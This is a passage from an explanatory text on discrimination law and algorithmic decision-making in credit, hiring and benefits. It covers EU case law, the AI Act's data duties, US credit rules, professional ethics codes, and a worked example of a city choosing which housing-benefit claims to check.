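The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers employment, housing and services offered to the public, including loans. A neutral criterion counts as indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that it did not discriminate.

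A criterion is appropriate only if it achieves its purpose. DUO's use of age and type of education would fail this part of the test because both are weak predictors. The invented lender's use of postcode would pass because postcode does predict default, but the lender would have more trouble showing that postcode is necessary, since the model performs almost as well without it. Even a necessary criterion can fail the test if its harm is disproportionate to its benefit.

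The directive has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and the EU's Court of Justice has sometimes required a close connection between the criterion used and a specific ethnic group. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a car loan applicant, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, because country of birth alone does not determine ethnicity and the rule applied to everyone born outside those countries instead of singling out one ethnic group.

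This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the directive's purpose. A rule that burdens many minorities at once can do more harm than a rule that burdens one, yet it may be harder to challenge. An auditor who combines all minorities into one category, as in the lender's 42 percent figure, should therefore also report results for each group where the groups are large enough.

### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

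The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters more in Europe because a good business reason can't excuse direct discrimination by sex or ethnic origin. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice explained how a neutral criterion can count as direct discrimination.

Elisabeth Dekker applied to be an instructor at a Dutch youth centre and told the selection committee that she was three months pregnant. The committee considered her the best candidate. The centre rejected her because its insurer would not cover her sick pay during maternity leave, and the centre could not afford to pay both her and a replacement. It said it had nothing against women, and all the candidates were women.

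The Court held that this was direct discrimination. Only women can become pregnant, so refusing someone because of pregnancy is refusing her because of her sex. It didn't matter that the centre had a financial reason, that no man had applied, or that the centre was not at fault.

Most women are not pregnant, so a proxy can count as the attribute itself without identifying every member of the group. But everyone the criterion harms must belong to the group, and this must follow from the criterion itself. A postcode where 95 percent of residents belong to a minority doesn't meet this standard, since the lender also refuses the other 5 percent. The twenty traits in the managers' example would not meet it either. Weerts and colleagues would count some algorithmic proxies as the attribute, but *Dekker* gives clear support only where everyone harmed belongs to the group.

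Using a proxy can also be direct discrimination, depending on why the organisation chose it. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had, in a mostly Roma district, mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground, where customers couldn't read them. Elsewhere it put them at about eye level. The company said the height was a response to tampering and illegal connections. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and the Court held that the law protected her too, because she suffered from the same measure.

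The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian authorities but explained how to reach it. The practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. Evidence could include the company's stated belief that Roma customers were mainly responsible for meter tampering, its failure to document the tampering, and its treatment of everyone in the district as a suspect. If the practice discriminated only indirectly, the company still had to show that it could not protect its meters in a less humiliating way.

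*CHEZ* is the closest precedent for the invented lender, since both cases concern a rule about a neighbourhood. If an analyst added postcode because "people from there don't pay", and by "people from there" meant an ethnic group, a court could find direct discrimination. If the software selected postcode from a long list of variables because it improved accuracy, the lender would more likely face a claim of indirect discrimination. This resembles the American distinction, but a European lender that avoids a claim of direct discrimination still has to answer one of indirect discrimination.

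### What the AI Act requires

Discrimination law lets people challenge a system after it has harmed them. The EU AI Act requires checks beforehand for high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and decisions about public benefits. Tools for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the credit category.

Article 10 makes providers responsible for the quality of their training, validation and test data. They have to

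- record where the data came from and why someone originally collected them,
- state what the data are supposed to measure,
- examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially if the system's outputs affect its future inputs,
- take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and
- identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance.

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The second duty could expose a biased target, because a hospital supplier that had to write down "we use cost to measure the need for care" would at least have to notice the substitution. The reference to future inputs covers feedback like that from the repeated benefit checks.

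Article 10 concerns data and sets no limit on the disparity in a system's results. Representative data would not have corrected the health algorithm's biased target. A provider can follow every step, conclude that a remaining gap is acceptable, and still lose a discrimination case.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026, which also widened the permission to use sensitive data for bias tests, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until someone changes their design significantly. A lender that buys a scoring system in 2026 could therefore use it for years without Article 10 applying, although the discrimination directives already apply.

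### One lender under each law

The table applies if nobody at the lender intended to exclude minority applicants and a court accepts the model without postcode as a realistic alternative.

| Law | Loans covered | What the case depends on | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law under the 2026 rule | All | Whether the lender used postcode in order to exclude a group | Lender |
| US Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Whether the alternative serves the lender about as well | Applicant |
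| New Jersey's rule, as the bankers describe it | Home loans | Whether the lender can prove that no such alternative exists | Applicant |
| EU ban on direct discrimination | All | Whether origin was a reason for using postcode, or is inseparable from it | Lender |
| EU ban on indirect discrimination | All | Whether the lender can prove that postcode is necessary | Applicant |

Small changes to the facts would alter these results. If dropping postcode raised defaults from 4 to 8 percent, the lender would have a much stronger defence under all three laws that now favour the applicant. If postcode disadvantaged older people instead of an ethnic minority, national law might help the applicant, but the EU directives would not, because they cover age discrimination in employment but not in lending.

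The applicant also has to find out about the gap between groups. Much of the data on race that American mortgage lenders collect is public, so an outsider can calculate approval rates for each group. A European applicant has a stronger claim in theory but usually has no such figures. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected job applicant has no right to see the file of the person who got the job. A court may treat a company's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination, but the applicant first needs some reason to suspect the company.

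## What is the analyst responsible for?

The hypothetical lender could truthfully tell a court that it did not use race, and DUO could have said the same about origin. Depending on the law, that answer may win the case. The people who built the model may still have failed to do their job properly, and that matters even where nobody can sue.

Leaving out race doesn't rebut a complaint about proxies, the target, the data or the way staff used the scores. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes what may be the most lenient reading of American credit law. On this reading, a system that predicts something the business needs to know would count as non-discriminatory if its inputs were neither protected attributes nor proxies for them. Even then, a lender that left out race would also have to show that none of its features is a proxy for race, which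 it can hardly know without some data on race.

Analysts can also give the same answer whether they looked for a disparity or avoided looking. Suppose analysts at two banks build identical models. One estimates applicants' race, finds that dropping a feature would halve the gap between racial groups with almost no downside, and reports this. The other never checks. Only the second can sincerely claim not to have known of a problem. This is a bad excuse because it works only for analysts who don't check.

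### Intention, foresight and authority

One view is that analysts deserve blame only for discrimination they intend. People judge someone who sets out to exclude a group more harshly than someone whose model does so by accident. Since nearly every feature correlates with some protected attribute, a broader rule might seem to make every analyst guilty. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Sonia Katyal calls careless designers' failures to notice bias "innocent by nature", but warns that these failures can reproduce past prejudice.

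In most other work, though, people are to blame for carelessness. An engineer who skips the brake test is to blame for a resulting crash, even though she didn't want one. Taken strictly, the first view would excuse an analyst who measured a disparity that served no purpose and released the model anyway to meet a deadline. As in *Feeney*, the analyst acted in spite of the harm and not because of it. Blaming people for what they know as well as what they intend would make that analyst responsible, but other analysts could then avoid blame by not checking for disparities.

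A second view holds analysts to the same standard as other professionals. They answer for disparities that a competent person would have foreseen and could have checked cheaply. Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known formula for carelessness in a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

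B < P × L.

Redress for DUO's students will cost the Dutch state a total of about 141 million euros. If a proper evaluation had cost 100,000 euros, a 1 in 1,400 chance of avoiding that bill would have justified it. Nobody at DUO knew the cost of redress in advance, but even an estimate that was far too low would have justified the evaluation.

What an analyst can foresee depends on what the profession knows. When DUO began scoring students in 2012, computer scientists had been publishing on proxies for four years, so an analyst who is surprised by them in 2026 has not kept up. However, the amount of work a check takes limits the analyst's duty to do it. A team of researchers failed to find out how neural networks recognise race in x-rays, so a hospital's analyst isn't careless for failing too. If the hospital records race, comparing a diagnostic model's error rates between racial groups takes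 much less work.

The analyst's duty has to be to check for disparities and report them, not to guarantee equal results. Some disparity is foreseeable in almost every model, and the analyst may have neither the means to remove it nor the right to decide whether it is acceptable.

A third view places responsibility mainly with the people who choose a system's purpose and act on its scores. Many lenders divide the work this way. An engineer told Black and colleagues that the fair-lending team only gives advice. An executive may decide that a less discriminatory model isn't worth its cost, and the business then takes on the legal risk. But managers choose among the options that analysts show them. For example, using cost to stand in for illness determines which patients get help, even though it looks like a technical detail, and a manager who never hears about that choice hasn't really made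 it.

The three views give different verdicts on analysts with common excuses:

| The analyst | Only intention counts | Foreseeable, cheap checks count | Decision-makers answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no data on the group | Excused | Excused if there was no affordable way to get or estimate the data | Whoever decided not to collect the data answers |
| Can't change the model | Excused | Has to report the problem | The manager who approved the model answers |
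| Bought the score from a vendor | Excused | Has to test it on the organisation's own cases | The buyer's management answers, perhaps with the vendor |

Missing data is a better excuse for some attributes than for others. Most organisations already know people's ages. Lenders can estimate race from names and addresses, but one interviewee found data on disability much harder to collect. Organisations can also choose not to collect data. Black and colleagues think lenders had a reason to avoid asking borrowers their race, even where the law allowed it, because regulators accepted estimates.

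An analyst without authority can still send a written finding to someone who has it. Most of the responsibility for using the model then passes to that person, unless the analyst softened the finding. At a lender that keeps test results away from its modellers, a modeller can't report a gap but can ask whether anyone has looked for one.

When an organisation buys a score, the vendor knows the target, the features and the training data, but the buyer knows what happened to its own applicants and can compare results across groups without seeing any code. American credit law gives lenders a good reason to do so, because it applies to them and not to companies that only sell credit scores. In hiring, the extent of a vendor's liability is at issue in the Workday case. Before the sale, the buyer should ask what the score predicts, on whom the vendor tested it, and whether the contract allows the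 buyer to run its own tests, because the vendor has little reason to agree to such tests afterwards.

The second view best explains responsibility for the analyst's own work, and the third for the decision to use it. The two views are compatible, because a manager's responsibility doesn't cancel the analyst's. Intention still affects how harshly to judge the analyst or the manager.

### What professional codes and standards require

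The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) apply to anyone who works with data or models, whatever their job title. They forbid statistical work that "knowingly" creates or perpetuates unfair outcomes. This covers outcomes the analyst knows about but doesn't intend, though it seems to excuse an analyst who never checked. Another clause narrows that excuse by requiring analysts to try to understand and reduce "known or suspected" biases in their data and methods.

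The guidelines are most specific about disclosure. Analysts have to explain where the data came from, which biases they know of, how they handled missing values and whether they tested many hypotheses. If a model makes repeated decisions, they also need plans to monitor its performance and retire it if it fails. The guidelines are vaguest about comparing groups, which analysts should do "when feasible and relevant". An appendix tells organisations to avoid practices that create or perpetuate discrimination, and it omits the word "knowingly". It also tells them to expect the same ethical practice from their vendors. So the employer has the stricter duty, which fits the third view.

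The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, sets a higher standard for individuals. Its code (ACM, 2018) requires people responsible for unintended harm to undo or reduce it as far as possible. They should consider everyone a system might affect, take "extraordinary care" with machine learning, and often reassess systems whose risks they can't predict. They must also report signs of risk, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, but only after careful assessment. The code lists many protected characteristics, including union membership and military status, but it doesn't define the "prejudicial" discrimination it forbids or mention proxies.

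Both documents tell professionals to collect no more personal data than necessary. Data on ethnicity are necessary if an organisation has no other reliable way to test for discrimination, though it might use this rule as a reason not to ask for them.

Neither society can stop anyone from working as an analyst. The American Statistical Association's ethics committee has no authority to rule on ethical matters. ACM's ethics committee handles complaints about breaches of its code, according to the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, but only members have to commit to the code.

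Two technical standards are aimed more at organisations. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists fairness "with harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. NIST is now revising the framework. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, the White House wants references to diversity, equity and inclusion removed. The guide warns readers not to cut back on bias testing in response, because changes to a voluntary framework don't affect their legal duties.

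The engineering society IEEE has a standard on algorithmic bias (IEEE, 2024). It covers how to choose data for validating a model, how to define the uses for which the model is suitable, and how to stop people from misreading its results, for example by taking a correlation for a cause. A score that works for one population may fail for another, so someone has to tell the user where it stops being valid, a problem the other documents treat only generally. But the standard is about processes, and following them doesn't settle how much disparity is acceptable.

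Ceccon and colleagues also complain that flexible regulatory rules leave practitioners unsure what counts as enough effort to find and correct bias. They propose a "data bias profile", a set of measurements of under-representation, label bias and proxies that an analyst would publish with a dataset. They call it a proof of concept.

### What lenders do in practice

Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at regulated lenders described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Companies outside these laws don't always have one. The main reason for this difference is that regulators regularly examine lenders, whether or not anyone has complained. Interviewees worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. One lawyer, describing a test for disparities, said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had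 seen no regular testing there.

Many lenders test only for race and sex because regulators have seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other characteristics. The red, yellow and green lists of features have no official thresholds. Sharma notes that practitioners like to sort features into low, medium and high risk but have no clear way to set the boundaries across different groups. The same feature could therefore be yellow at one bank and red at another.

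Some lenders take shortcuts that are hard to defend. One treats a model as low-risk if the gap between groups in predicted default rates is no larger than the gap in their past default rates, which assumes the past records are unbiased. Another often skips testing if a model uses only ordinary credit data, partly because its staff aren't sure what they would change. When a lender does find a disparity, it typically writes a memo for the regulator that describes the model, the test results, any less discriminatory alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Several interviewees thought that lenders could end up focusing on this paperwork instead of finding a better model.

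Staff who want to do more than paperwork often have to rely on persuasion. One asked colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing. Others gave up, and some left their jobs because of the rule that separates modellers from the people who test for bias.

None of the interviewees came from small lenders or state regulators, and people tend to present their own work favourably. Interviews also can't show how much discrimination the teams prevented. Earlier research summarised by Black and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere. Practitioners at technology companies struggled to choose measures of fairness and to decide which groups to put first, and companies subject to discrimination and privacy law often appeared to comply without changing their behaviour.

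The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact. Even before its 2026 rule, the Bureau said in a memo that it would stop bias assessments based solely on statistics. If lenders tested mainly because of examinations, they will probably test less.

### A city chooses which benefit claims to check

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and can check 2,000 claims a year. A quarter of claimants have a migration background. The city doesn't record which claimants these are, but the national statistics office will count how many are on any list of claimants. An analyst has to build a system for choosing which claims to check.

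The analyst asks the head of benefits what the checks are for. "Fraud" is too vague, because some overpayments are honest mistakes and others are the city's own fault. They agree to look for overpayments that arose because a claimant didn't report a change. The analyst records who made this choice and which alternatives they considered, including checking claimants at random. If the head of benefits instead says that people from a certain immigrant neighbourhood are the problem, the analyst should stop and go to the city's lawyers, because after *CHEZ* a remark like that could help to prove direct discrimination.

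**Target.** The city's old records cover only claims that caseworkers chose to check, so the analyst asks for a year of random checks. These produce the following results:

| Result of the check | Migration background (500 claims) | Others (1,500 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment caused by the city | 20 (4.0%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| Overpayment caused by an unreported change | 20 (4.0%) | 60 (4.0%) |
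| Any overpayment | 40 (8.0%) | 80 (5.3%) |

In this example, claimants with a migration background change jobs more often, and the city is slow to process changes in income. A model that predicted any overpayment would send inspectors to people who were overpaid only because of the city's delay. The analyst therefore keeps the agreed target and records that the sample is too small to rule out a difference of about 2 percentage points between the groups. The city also finds fewer cases in a year of random checks than it would with well-chosen ones. If the city refused to pay for the random checks, the analyst should tell the official who approves the system that nobody knows whether it works, and should refuse to call it validated.

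For each proposed feature, the analyst asks who suggested it, why it should predict unreported changes, and whether it could stand in for a protected attribute. The caseworkers suggest using interpreter requests, which the analyst rejects because they reveal origin and have no clear connection to unreported changes. The caseworkers also suggest shared addresses, since a claimant who shares an address might be hiding a partner's income. That is plausible, but relatives in immigrant families may share homes more often, so the analyst records both arguments and tests the feature. If a manager insisted on using interpreter requests anyway, the analyst should take the dispute to the lawyers before building anything.

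The analyst has only 80 cases to learn from, so they fit a simple regression with a few features, once with shared addresses and once without. To estimate how many cases each version would find, they score every claim in the random sample with a model fitted to the other claims, then look at the 100 highest scores. To compare selection rates, they score all 40,000 claimants and send the list of those selected to the statistics office.

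| Way of choosing claims | Cases found in 100 checks | Migration background: share checked | Others: share checked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.0 |
| Model with shared addresses | 12 | 9.0% | 3.7% | 2.5 |
| Model without shared addresses | 11 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 1.3 |

Including shared addresses nearly doubles the ratio and adds one case, and that extra case could easily be luck. The analyst recommends leaving them out and puts the table and its uncertainty in a memo to the elected official responsible for benefits, who makes the decision and signs it. The city already records age and sex, so the memo includes the same comparison for those. If a manager asked the analyst to remove the table, the analyst should refuse, because the official would then approve a system without knowing its main drawback.

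**Use.** Caseworkers may change the list but have to record a reason each time. Suppose they replace 200 of the 2,000 selected claims, and people with a migration background filed 60 of the claims removed and 160 of the claims added. The ratio then rises from 1.3 to 1.6. Before the system starts, the official should set a limit for the ratio, such as 1.5. If the ratio exceeds the limit, the city suspends these changes until someone has reviewed the reasons. If the city ignores the limit, the analyst should report this to the official in writing.

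The city makes another 200 random checks every year to see whether the system still works. About 50 of these would involve people with a migration background and would turn up perhaps two cases, so the analyst has to combine several years of results before comparing the groups. Claimants also need a way to contest a decision, and the city needs to set a date when the system will end unless the official renews it.

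If an analyst raises a serious problem and gets no answer, whistleblowing may become necessary under the ACM code. But it can end the analyst's career, and the company may treat details of its model as trade secrets. Katyal therefore argues for stronger whistleblower protection. Refusing to sign a false statement is usually safer than going public, and a dated memo will show later what the analyst knew and whom they told.

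### Does testing create evidence against the employer?

A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing for bias when the law doesn't require it could add to a company's legal risk. Some law firms offer to limit that risk; DLA Piper (2025), for example, advertises "privileged bias testing". In the United States, legal privilege generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, so an opponent usually can't obtain the lawyer's report. But privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as who got a loan, and a company that relies on the report to prove its good faith may have to disclose it. Keeping the report secret can also mean that the modellers who need the results don't see them.

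The objection has some force, because a car lender in a state without its own disparate-impact rule may now be legally safer if it doesn't test. But it could still be turning away people who would repay. Elsewhere, not testing carries its own risk, since someone who obtains the company's decisions may be able to calculate a disparity the company never measured. In the Earnest case, the Massachusetts attorney general treated the failure to test as part of the wrongdoing.

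The most damaging document is probably a test result showing a problem that nobody dealt with. A company can reduce that risk by deciding, before it runs the test, who will receive the results and how quickly they have to respond.

### Who should settle the political questions?

Analysts should not decide how much accuracy to give up for more equal results, since nobody elected them. But an analyst who hands over only one model has already made that decision. In the benefit example, an analyst who delivered only the version with shared addresses would have made the choice without telling anyone there was one.

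The choice can also involve several groups. An engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders have to work across a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, and interviewees found it hard to reduce every disparity at once. No statistical test can determine which group should come first, but the ACM code gives priority to the needs of less advantaged people when groups' interests conflict. An official may disagree with the code but may not choose an option that the law forbids, and the analyst should point out any option that might be unlawful.

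The analyst is responsible for measuring the options, explaining how uncertain the measurements are and making a recommendation. If the city's official reads the memo and chooses random checks, knowing that the model would probably find more than twice as many cases, the analyst has done the job as well as if the official had chosen the model.
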